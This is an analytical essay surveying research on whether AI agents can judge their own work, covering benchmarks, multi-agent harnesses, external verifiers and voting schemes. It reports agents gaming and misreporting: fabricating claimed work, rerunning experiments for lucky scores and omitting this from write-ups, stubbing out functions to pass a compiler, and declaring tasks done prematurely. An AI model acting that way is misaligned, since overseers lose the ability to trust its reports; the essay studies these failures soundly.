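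The coauthors disagree about why the agents never changed course. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they were locked into early conclusions and could no longer use evidence against them. The agents' opening hypotheses were good, which is some evidence against a lack of creativity, but the first few ideas on a problem are usually the easiest. One test would be to give a fresh copy of the model the list of failed approaches and ask it for a new one. If the copy came up with a promising approach, the original agent was probably locked in, and a harness that periodically restarts agents should help. If it didn't, restarts would add expense without helping.

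### How many claimed improvements were real

Kirgis and colleagues read two projects closely but could not measure how often agents misread their own experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this using the records of 119 existing runs in which agents trained language models or designed computer chips.

One method turns each record of an agent's work into a graph. Some nodes hold what the agent did, such as running a test or changing the code, and others hold what it stated, such as a belief or a prediction. A language model picks these out, and ordinary software discards any item whose supporting quotation doesn't appear word for word in the record. The model then answers narrow questions about how the items relate, voting three times on each, and the software connects each statement to the actions that tested it.

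Suppose an agent writes that a higher learning rate will speed up training, runs the experiment and sees training slow down. The graph links the prediction to the experiment and marks the prediction as contradicted. If the agent never runs the experiment, the prediction stays untested, however confidently the agent repeats it. Most of the scores then have the form

score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered.

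Every experiment, for example, is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run, the agent launched 62 experiments and took 30 of these opportunities (48%), counting only conclusions it never had to withdraw. The graph doesn't show whether the conclusions were true, so Shi and colleagues used two benchmarks that had logged the real result of each experiment. These were the "speedrun", a race to train a small language model as fast as possible, with 310 such experiments, and Chip-Bench, a set of chip-design tasks, with 150.

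| Share of experiments that | Agent called it an improvement | Agent called it no improvement | Agent gave no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| set a new best for the run (speedrun) | 16% | 1% | 3% |
| set a new best for the run (Chip-Bench) | 29% | 20% | 31% |
| led to a later experiment (speedrun) | 91% | 20% | 33% |
| led to a later experiment (Chip-Bench) | 52% | 60% | 51% |

The paper's headline claim, that only 16–29% of claimed improvements were real, comes from the first two figures in the "improvement" column. It concerns the agents' readings of single experiments in the middle of a run, not their final reports, and it combines the results of different agents. An improvement counted as real only if the experiment beat the best result so far in that run. An agent could therefore be right that an experiment improved on the version it had just modified, but still be counted as wrong because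 an earlier version had done better.

With that allowance, the agent's verdicts on the speedrun were overconfident but informative. An experiment it called an improvement was sixteen times as likely to set a new best as one it called no improvement. Shi and colleagues attribute the false wins to noise, because rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most deliberate changes did. Some of the "real" improvements were probably also due to noise. On Chip-Bench the verdicts were almost uninformative, since experiments without a verdict set a new best slightly more often than those the agent called improvements.

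The speedrun agents' control worked, in that they acted on what they believed, but this carried their monitoring errors into later experiments. They built on 91% of the experiments they considered improvements, so 60% of their follow-up experiments started from a false improvement. Nearly the opposite happened in the shadow evaluations, where the agents received fairly accurate criticism and did little with it.

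The records also show signs that agents settle too early. Among runs of the same task, higher-ranked ones tended to try more new ideas in their second half (a correlation of 0.53), while the number of steps made no difference. On Chip-Bench, the fourth and later attempts at an idea made up 36% of the experiments but produced only 10% of the real gains. No Chip-Bench run used all its time, and the typical run stopped after 19% of it.

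These are correlations, and an agent that understands the task better may both have more ideas and use them better. Comparing two runs by the same model on the same task removes most of that problem. In 11 of 16 such pairs, the higher-scoring run had tried more new ideas late in the run. Chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in ten.

All the tasks in this study have a score, so none is strictly open-ended. The agents misread their results even though a score was available, and an agent on a project like Personas doesn't have one.

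### Is the gap between the two kinds of task growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with a clear check and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence on open-ended tasks is the shadow evaluations, which all three also worked on. On tasks with a clear check, agents in similar harnesses can now reproduce published studies far better than they could two years ago, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself.

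AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains why the gap would matter. If agents speed up a share *f* of research by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Making 80% of the work a hundred times faster makes the whole job only 4.8 times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before. If that 20% consists of deciding what to study and whether the answer is any good, faster coding won't shorten it.

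There is good evidence that a gap exists, but much less that it is growing. Showing growth would require measurements of open-ended work at two dates, and the shadow evaluations cover only one. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were still planning to repeat them with better models and harnesses. Until there is a second set of results, it is unclear whether open-ended performance is standing still or rising from a low start.

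Most other studies of newer models also find that agents do open-ended research badly. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine frontier agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. None of the 135 papers met all of them, though this is a demanding standard because missing one condition fails the paper. More worryingly, 114 papers (84%) failed the integrity check, most often because the agents claimed work they hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted their own records. The honest reporting in the two shadow evaluations is evidently not typical.

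Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that neither model had seen. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains once Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and it seems to have copied older techniques. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its result may understate what the underlying model can do.

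Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 acknowledged there that some of its repeat runs had no purpose except to get a luckier score. When the models wrote up their work, Sol left the repeats out and Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention. This is a failure of reporting, because both models recognised the noise and presented it as progress anyway, whereas the speedrun agents may have mistaken it for progress.

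GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 took the same test later, but their training data probably included the human paper. Astra scored highest of all by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method is known to work. Giving up on a working approach and persisting with a dead end both involve misjudging what a few failed experiments prove.

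### Evidence that agents can do open-ended research

The best result on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight problems from AI development, such as preparing training data. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best attempts from a group of 24 human experts with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% of the experimental computing to reach the same score, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost. The multiplier's confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 is probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

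This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can't learn from their experiments. A model that mistook noise for progress as often as the speedrun agents did would waste much of its computing. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model named in the studies by Kirgis or Shi and their colleagues, so some of their findings may already be out of date.

But TasteVal does not test whether a model can choose its own standard of success, because the problem is fixed and the model receives a score for its work. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reports that the benchmark's designers say they chose tasks with quick, easily verified results and that their experts may not represent the most experienced researchers. The trend also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final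 performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) comes closer to separating the choice of a question from the work on it. It compares AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. This result is what one would expect if choosing the standard is the harder part, but a comparison with one scholar in one field can't settle much.

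Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more optimistic. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that he now expects AI that can fully improve itself to become possible in 2027, a year earlier than he previously expected. He bases this partly on TasteVal and partly on recent mathematical results that look creative.

AI systems have now solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is a serious objection to any claim that models simply lack creativity. A proof checker doesn't help a system think of an approach, so the system has to choose one, work on it without knowing whether it leads anywhere, and drop it if it doesn't. But a checker does let the developer run many attempts and keep the one that succeeds. If the Personas agent had produced a hundred papers, someone would still have had to find the good one.

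In an OpenAI survey, the company's typical researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months. Researchers wouldn't give up that much for useless work. But in everyday research, people choose the questions and decide which answers to keep, so the survey is weak evidence of how well an agent would do with nobody to tell it that a paper isn't good enough.

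## Tests, reviewers and voting in place of self-assessment

An agent that can't tell whether its work is good enough may still do good work if there is an external check, which assesses the work without relying on the agent that did it. Some checks don't use a model. A test suite compares a program's results with the expected ones, a proof checker confirms each step of a proof, and a database query counts the records that have arrived. Other checks have a second model review the work.

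An agent's arguments can't change the result of a test, but a test covers only what its author thought to check. A reviewing model can detect problems that nobody anticipated, but it can also accept bad work and reject good work, as the models in the BOBA study often did.

### How a harness takes over the judging

Suppose again that an agent has to move ten database tables to a new server. Before it starts, someone writes a test for each table that checks whether the old and new copies hold the same records. The harness gives the agent one table at a time and runs that table's test whenever the agent reports that it has finished. The harness measures progress by counting the tables that match, so it doesn't rely on the agent's own assessment.

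If twelve customers are missing from the new server, the harness sends the agent a list of them. The agent still has to find the cause and fix it. The run ends when all ten tables match. If the time or money runs out first, the harness gives a person the list of failed comparisons.

Replacing self-assessment with an outside check works only if the harness gathers its own evidence. Claude Code's `/goal` command lets a user set a condition for finishing. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent has met the condition, hasn't met it yet, or can't meet it. If the condition isn't met yet, the agent gets the reason and another turn.

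According to Anthropic's documentation, this second model can't run commands or open files. If the agent claims that all tests pass but hasn't run them, the second model has only the conversation to judge by. Anthropic therefore advises users to specify the proof they want, such as the result of a test command. A user can also have the harness run a script after every turn that lets the agent stop only if the tests pass.

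### What Anthropic changed in its harnesses

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes what went wrong when Claude Opus 4.5 worked through many sessions on a brief request, such as one to build a copy of the Claude chat website. The agent began each session with no memory of the previous one. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that some features worked, and declare the job done.

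Anthropic's solution was to have the first session expand the request into a list of over 200 features, all marked as failing. In each later session, the agent read the list and a progress log, checked that the website still ran, worked on one unfinished feature, then saved its changes and updated the log. Anthropic prompted the agent to edit the list only by changing a feature's status, and never to delete or rewrite a test.

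The list showed which features remained, but the agent still decided when a feature passed. It often marked features as complete after testing parts of the code, without noticing that the features didn't work for a user. When Anthropic told it to test in a real browser and gave it the tools to do so, it found bugs that weren't apparent from the code. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic but gives no figures. The agent couldn't see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, and features that used them tended to have more bugs.

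*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes Anthropic's next approach, which used one agent to build and another to evaluate. Agents asked to evaluate their own work had tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. A third agent, the planner, first turned a request of a few sentences into a full specification. Before the builder wrote any code for a stage, it agreed with the evaluator on the criteria for "done", and one stage had 27 of them. The evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and sent the work back if any score fell below a set threshold.

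Rajasekaran asked this harness and a single agent, both using Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but its characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. This is one comparison on one request, and the harness also had a planner and used far more computing, so the evaluator may not account for all of the improvement.

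The evaluator didn't work well at first. It found real problems, then concluded they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and revised its prompt over several rounds. Even then, it missed bugs in features it hadn't tested thoroughly.

Newer models made some of these measures unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit, so Anthropic's harness regularly restarted it with a clean context and a handover note. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the restarts became "dead weight". With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also dropped the separate stages and had the evaluator check the program only after the builder finished. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the evaluator still found that the record button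 didn't record and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

### The part that tests played in the Bun port

The port of Bun shows how much existing tests can help with a long task. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and in May 2026 its creator used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that about 64 agents at a time, running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

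Bun already had a test suite written in TypeScript. The tests ran Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version without being rewritten. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner could therefore define success as behaving like the old program, an unusually precise goal for a project of this size.

The agents wrote the first draft without using the tests, though. They translated the files one by one, and two reviewing agents read every change, but none of the code worked yet. The Rust compiler then produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among the agents. The tests could run only after the agents had fixed these errors. In the first full run, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. The agents could thus use the compiler errors and test failures to see what to fix next, and Sumner could use them to see how much was left, without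 relying on an agent's estimate.

An agent can also pass a check without doing the intended work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging the new version, Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

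The port still introduced 19 known regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a Rust check that the compiler removes from release versions, so the program worked for developers but failed for some users. In another, an agent had left in a placeholder value that limited the number of filenames, and large projects hit the limit. Neither the reviewers nor the full test suite caught these faults.

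Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions, so the agents didn't work alone. But no one person could have judged a million lines of new code in that time without the tests.

### Ten days reproducing a research result

*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, September 2026) describes a research project that an agent ran for ten days while a person checked in once a day. The agent's task was to reproduce a published finding that reinforcement learning collapses when a model trains on examples from too old a version of itself, but that a mathematical correction keeps training stable. The agent reproduced the result at two model sizes.

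The harness woke the main agent 211 times, at intervals. Each time, the agent read the state of the project from files, made decisions and wrote the new state back. The harness blocked the session from ending until the agent had written the new state. The agent therefore didn't need to remember the project, and it kept working through 47 context resets.

Before each experiment, the agent wrote down its hypothesis, what would count as success, a rule for stopping early and a limit on resources. Each time it woke later, it applied those rules to the results. The agent therefore set the conditions for stopping before it had any disappointing results to explain away. Rules set in advance can still be flawed. A reviewing agent, which saw the plan and the evidence but not the conversation, found that one planned rule would have compared a method with its rival during a temporary dip in the rival's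 performance. The main agent rewrote the rule before recording a result.

The reviewer ran 30 times and made seven critical findings. One was that the models in training could pass an automatic check without solving the task. Nijkamp and colleagues don't report how many faults the reviewer missed or how often it raised false alarms.

The main agent also supervised other agents, with some success. Three of them had worked alone on getting a large model to train on a single machine. When they finished, each training step still took 958 seconds, and they had not found out why it was so slow. The main agent then wrote six ranked hypotheses and gave a new worker fresh directions every half hour. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds.

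Instructions alone didn't always work. A worker agent stopped while a job it was supposed to watch was still running, which left a machine idle. The main agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The harness then began blocking workers from stopping while the jobs they were watching were still running, and the problem didn't recur. Harness rules were also more reliable than written advice in the experiments on useless search results.

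Nijkamp and colleagues describe their project as an existence proof, because it was a single run with nothing to compare it to. The agent also knew what result it was looking for, an advantage that the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues lacked.

### A million steps without an error

A harness can also find errors by having a model do the same step several times and comparing the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi with a system called MAKER. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models that try to write out a whole solution usually fail beyond five or six disks.

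MAKER made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for each move. The prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position. The harness collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call.

Suppose each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins a step with probability

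1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error.

| Lead required | 0.1% of answers wrong | 1% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% | almost 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

When 0.1% of answers are wrong, each extra vote in the required lead makes an error at a given step about a thousand times less likely, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger. MAKER needed at least three calls per move, or more than three million in total, and solved the puzzle without an error.

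The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake every time it sees certain positions, voting will select the wrong answer. In a test on 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini never got the same move wrong in both of two attempts. That rules out a strong tendency to repeat errors but not a weak one, because at an error rate near 0.1%, even independent errors would almost never coincide. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

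Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About 10% of answers beyond roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. The harness could therefore use an answer's length to detect likely errors, without relying on the model's stated confidence.

All of this depends on knowing in advance how to divide up the task. The puzzle splits into single moves, and the only information the next call needs about the past is the position of the disks. If the harness had asked for 1,000 moves at a time from a model with a 1% error rate per move, about one attempt in 23,000 would have been entirely correct, and the vote requires at least three correct attempts. The harness also counts two correct answers together only if they are identical, which is easy to achieve with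 a move but not with a paragraph.

Voting can't correct a bad plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model calls only had to carry it out. If the strategy had been wrong, voting would still have selected each of its steps. Voting also lowers accuracy when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of choosing correctly from 40% to 23%.

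Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether models could carry out a very long procedure, and their result shows that a system can do so without any of its parts monitoring the whole.

### Kambhampati's case for external verifiers

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argue that language models are good at suggesting plans but can't be relied on to verify them. They propose that a model suggest a plan and a separate verifier test it against a formal description of the problem. If the verifier finds a fault, the model tries again. The loop may never produce a plan, but any plan it accepts is correct by the verifier's standard, however unreliable the model is.

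Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati found that GPT-4 did worse on planning problems and puzzles when it critiqued its own answers, and better when a sound verifier checked them. Most of the benefit remained when the verifier gave no detailed criticism and the model just tried again, so the model benefited mainly from a reliable signal of when to stop. These results agree with Huang and colleagues' 2023 findings on self-correction, but GPT-4 is now a very old model.

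Someone must still write the verifier and decide what counts as done. Bun's developers had built their tests over years of work on the old version. A new product has no such suite, and a weak suite can mislead. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench are due to inadequate tests or leaked answers.

When a model writes the checks, they still depend on its judgement. In Anthropic's first harness, an agent wrote the list of 200 features. If it had left one out, no agent in a later session would have noticed the omission. Criteria written by a person can also have unexpected effects. In Rajasekaran's criteria for website design, a phrase about "museum quality" made the designs more alike.

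In the scheme that Kambhampati and his colleagues propose, a model can draft the formal description of a kind of problem, and an expert corrects it. This is worth the expert's effort when the same description serves thousands of problems, such as scheduling deliveries. It is harder to justify for a research question that an agent will study only once, because writing the check may take as much insight as answering the question.

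The argument for external checks is strongest where people can say in advance what a correct result looks like. A verifier for the Personas paper could have confirmed that the code ran and the figures matched the data, but not whether counting cheerful words is a sensible measure of cheerfulness, unless someone had already thought of that objection.

### Is a fresh copy of the model an external check?

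Many harnesses use the same model to do the work and to review it. The reviewer starts with an empty context, so it has no record of how the work was done. It counts as an external check under the definition above because it is a different agent with a different trajectory. But both agents have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in knowledge and many of the same preferences.

Whether a fresh copy of the same model can catch an agent's error depends on where the error comes from. An agent may overlook a bug because it has spent hours on one approach, or because its context contains its own mistaken explanation of why the code works. A fresh copy has neither problem. But if the model has learned a false fact about a programming language, the copy will probably accept code that relies on it.

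Suppose a finished program has 30 faults. A fresh copy of the model has a 60% chance of finding each of 15 faults, but it can't recognise the other 15 because they come from errors that every copy shares. One review leaves 21 faults on average, two leave about 17, and even ten leave 15. Fresh copies are therefore much better at catching mistakes specific to one run than mistakes the model makes consistently. A test or a different model might find some of the remaining faults.

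The clearest examples of faults that such reviewers found come from the Bun port. In one, the code passed a block of memory to another part of the program, then freed it while that part was still using it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer that saw only the changed lines, and none of the author's reasoning, found the error. However, Sumner had also told the reviewers to assume the code was wrong, and Kaddour and colleagues' test of a bug-finding prompt suggests that such an instruction can help by itself.

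Rajasekaran's experience also suggests that the instructions matter. A separate evaluator was still inclined to be generous towards work by a language model, but it was much easier to make sceptical than the agent that had done the work. Anthropic's evaluator could also operate the finished program, so it gathered evidence that the builder might never have seen. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read files but not run tests, and they greatly overrated the patches.

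A reviewer can approve very bad work. In a consultancy's tests, described on the Insight Tech APAC Blog (2026), a review step approved code that passed as few as 12 of the team's 38 unit tests. Running those tests before the review would have revealed the failures with almost no effort.

None of these cases compares a fresh copy with the original agent on the same work, with the same instructions and tools. They show that reviewers find real faults, but not how much of the benefit comes from the reviewer having no memory of doing the work.

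Reviews can also cost more than the work being reviewed. In each loop of the Bun port, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and one applied the corrections. The Insight Tech APAC Blog found that a cheap model can be expensive to use because its weaker code needs more rounds of review by a costlier model.

Like the extra checks discussed earlier, a review is worthwhile only if the work is wrong often enough. Rajasekaran found that the evaluator caught significant problems throughout a build with Opus 4.5, but that with Opus 4.6 it was unnecessary on tasks the model could already do reliably and still useful on harder ones.

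## Does open-ended performance require accurate self-assessment?

Agents judge their own work badly, and they also do open-ended work badly. Together these findings suggest that a system can't do such work well unless it judges itself well. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents fail at long open-ended tasks even though they have the skills that the parts of those tasks require.
2. When they fail, their self-assessment is wrong.
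3. The wrong self-assessment causes the failure.
4. Nothing outside the agent could do the job of its self-assessment.

The conclusion is that any system that does such tasks well must assess itself accurately.

### Do agents have the component skills?

Whether an agent has every component skill a task requires depends on what counts as a component. In the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 did the engineering well but didn't think of a better experiment when its reviewer objected to the old one. If inventing experiments counts as a component, the agent lacked a required skill, and that is enough to explain its failure. If it doesn't count, the agent can be said to have every component only because the list leaves out the skill it was missing.

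It is similarly unclear whether poor self-monitoring caused the timeouts that ended most of the failed runs in the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Some of those agents may have spent their time on the wrong things, which better monitoring could have prevented. Others may have been slow, or unable to do some part of the task.

One way to test whether an agent failed a long task for lack of skill would be to split the task into parts and give each part to a fresh copy of the agent. If the copies completed every part, the agent had the skills. Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment comes close to this test, because models that could nearly always do one addition still failed at a long series of them. But an agent can be skilled by ordinary standards and still fail a long task because of rare slips. It could improve either by catching those slips or by making fewer of them.

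### Is their self-assessment wrong when they fail?

Agents' assessments of their own work are often wrong. The forecasts for GPT-5.2-Codex's finished patches, for example, were about twice the true success rate. But other agents failed even though a correct assessment was available to them. On ImpasseBench, agents kept working after they had seen enough to know that they couldn't succeed. In the shadow evaluations, agents reported their own "Weak Reject" ratings when they handed in their first drafts.

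Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found that models can also fail to use their self-assessments on short problems. They asked nine models to rate their chance of success from 0 to 1 before starting each problem, and to rate their answer afterwards. The models did better on problems with high ratings, but they didn't consistently reason more about those with low ratings.

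Cao and colleagues then built a harness that acted on Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings. They used 100 problems with known answers to fit a rule for when to trust an answer. When the rule rejected an answer, the model tried again with a note of its earlier answers and doubts, but without its earlier reasoning. A final step chose among the attempts. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% across 1,859 problems in science, coding and visual reasoning.

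Much of that gain would have come from extra attempts alone. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them without any ratings reached 53.7%. The ratings did lower the cost, as the harness averaged 2.4 attempts and 78 cents per problem, compared with $1.42 for four attempts.

These results don't prove that the models ignored an assessment they already held, because asking a model about its confidence can prompt it to form a judgement it would not otherwise have formed. The premise would fit the evidence better if it covered self-assessment that is "wrong, missing or unused". If agents also fail because they don't use correct assessments, making the assessments more accurate won't be enough.

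### Does the wrong assessment cause the failure?

A bad self-assessment and a bad result can share a cause. Suppose an agent analysing a customer survey doesn't know that the angriest customers tend not to reply. Its ignorance makes the analysis wrong and the agent too confident in it. If someone lowered the agent's confidence from 90% to 20% and told it nothing else, the analysis would still be wrong. It would improve only if the lower confidence led the agent to do something useful, such as read about survey methods or ask a statistician.

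A clean test of whether accurate self-assessment improves performance would change the agent's opinion of its work without telling it anything else about the task. Most of the interventions that improved both self-assessment and results also gave the agent new information. When Anthropic had an agent test a website in a real browser, the agent found bugs it had missed, but the browser also gave it new facts. Training Qwen3 32B to ask questions helped it solve more tasks, but the answers contained the information it had been missing.

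The second version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench comes closer to answering this question, because its harness rejected false claims of completion. GPT-6 Astra typically claimed to have finished long before it reached a solution, so many of its successes probably followed a rejected claim. Correcting the agent's belief that it had finished seems to have prevented some failures.

The shadow evaluations count against the premise. The agents there received fairly accurate verdicts with detailed reasons, and their papers were still bad.

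Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, controlled for knowledge more strictly, though only on short problems. Tsui inserted the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after the model's mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake).

A model that recovers from 80% of users' mistakes but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own mistakes. Fourteen open non-reasoning models had an average blind spot of 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

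When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the mistake in the models' replies, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% and accuracy more than doubled. The word carries no information about the problem, so the models already had the knowledge they needed. This is good evidence that failing to re-examine an answer can cause a wrong result. But "Wait" also gives the model a second try, which can succeed even if the model never identified the first as wrong.

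The inserted mistakes were also easier to recognise than most. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3–10.8%. The models may not have known enough to recognise the rest, in which case the same gap in knowledge caused both the mistake and the failure to notice it.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In the ordinary fine-tuning data Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a model on 5,306 examples of error correction cut its blind spot by 76%. Current agents mostly run on reasoning models, so their blind spot is probably smaller.

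### Could something outside the agent do the job?

MAKER solved a million-move puzzle, and agents ported Bun using its test suite. Neither project relied on an agent to judge the overall work, but both had an exact description of success, which open-ended tasks lack. Wang and colleagues recommend checking an agent's progress reports against independent records of the task's state where these exist. For a research project, such records can show that a paper exists but not whether it is good.

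An agent that misjudges its own work could still perform well by relying on the judgement of people and other models. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, note that humans outsource much of their thinking to other people and to institutions. A scientist who overrates every paper she writes can still publish good work if her colleagues talk her out of publishing the bad ones.

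In the shadow evaluations, subagents that reviewed finished drafts found many of the faults that the experts found. The many small decisions made along the way, such as whether a disappointing result is worth a second look, are harder to review. Cost is part of the difficulty. Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding reviews cost 52 cents each. At that price, reviewing 1,000 decisions would cost $520, well within the $3,000 that each research agent had for running its model, but reviews that had to take in a longer history would cost more.

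Whether an outside judge refutes the argument depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the working agent, good research by an overconfident agent with a good reviewer would refute the conclusion. If the system includes the reviewer, the same project is an example of accurate self-assessment and is consistent with the conclusion. But the conclusion then means little more than that someone or something has to tell good work from bad, which is no reason to improve the working agent's own judgement instead of using a better reviewer.

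### Why present failures can't prove the conclusion

The first three premises describe agents that exist now. Even if all three are true, a later system could succeed without accurate self-assessment. Similarly, the flying machines that failed before 1903 lacked jet engines, but the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew without one.

The argument also needs the premise that no improvement in an agent's other abilities could make up for bad self-assessment. One reason to doubt this is that an agent could instead make fewer mistakes. To have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps, an agent can leave only about one mistake uncaught per 9,500 steps. It can do that by making a mistake every 100 steps and catching 99% of them, or by making one every 9,500 steps and catching none. The second agent may be very hard to build, especially for research, where most first ideas are wrong, but that doesn't show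 it is impossible.

A single system would refute the conclusion if it regularly did open-ended tasks well, in the view of experts, while assessing itself badly and getting no help from an outside judge. One good paper would not be enough, because it might be luck.

Claude Opus 5 was very good at rebuilding programs but usually underrated its work. This is only partial evidence that open-ended performance doesn't require accurate self-assessment, because the task wasn't open-ended. Hidden tests defined success.

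AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play chess far better than any human, is not a counterexample either, because chess is not open-ended and the program constantly assesses its chances. The rules determine when a game is over and who has won, so AlphaZero never has to decide what counts as good enough. During training it learned from the results of millions of games against itself. It chooses its moves using a neural network's estimates of the likely result from each position. AlphaZero does show that a system can be superhuman at a long task without a concept of itself.

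Evolution is a more interesting candidate for open-ended performance without self-assessment. It produced eyes and wings without a set target and without assessing anything. But organisms with bad eyes left fewer descendants, so the environment selected for better ones. If evolution counts as open-ended work, it is an example of external selection taking the place of self-assessment, with an enormous number of failed attempts.

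### How accurate is accurate enough?

Suppose an agent overstates every chance of success by 30 percentage points. It can take on any of four projects, each of which pays $1 if it succeeds and costs $1 if it fails.

| Project | True chance | Stated chance | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | −$0.80 |
| B | 25% | 55% | −$0.50 |
| C | 40% | 70% | −$0.20 |
| D | 60% | 90% | $0.20 |

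If the agent may choose only one project, it correctly picks D, so its overconfidence costs it nothing. If it may take on every project that it rates above 50%, it chooses B, C and D and expects to lose 50 cents. Someone who knew about the error could raise the threshold to 80%, and the agent would then take on only D. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 similarly became choosier and earned more, although its estimates stayed too high.

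A constant error also cancels out when the agent decides whether to keep working. If a draft has a 40% chance of acceptance now and would have a 55% chance after another day of work, an agent that overestimates by 30 points puts the chances at 70% and 85%. The gain is 15 points either way. So a badly calibrated agent can still make good decisions if it gets the order and the differences right.

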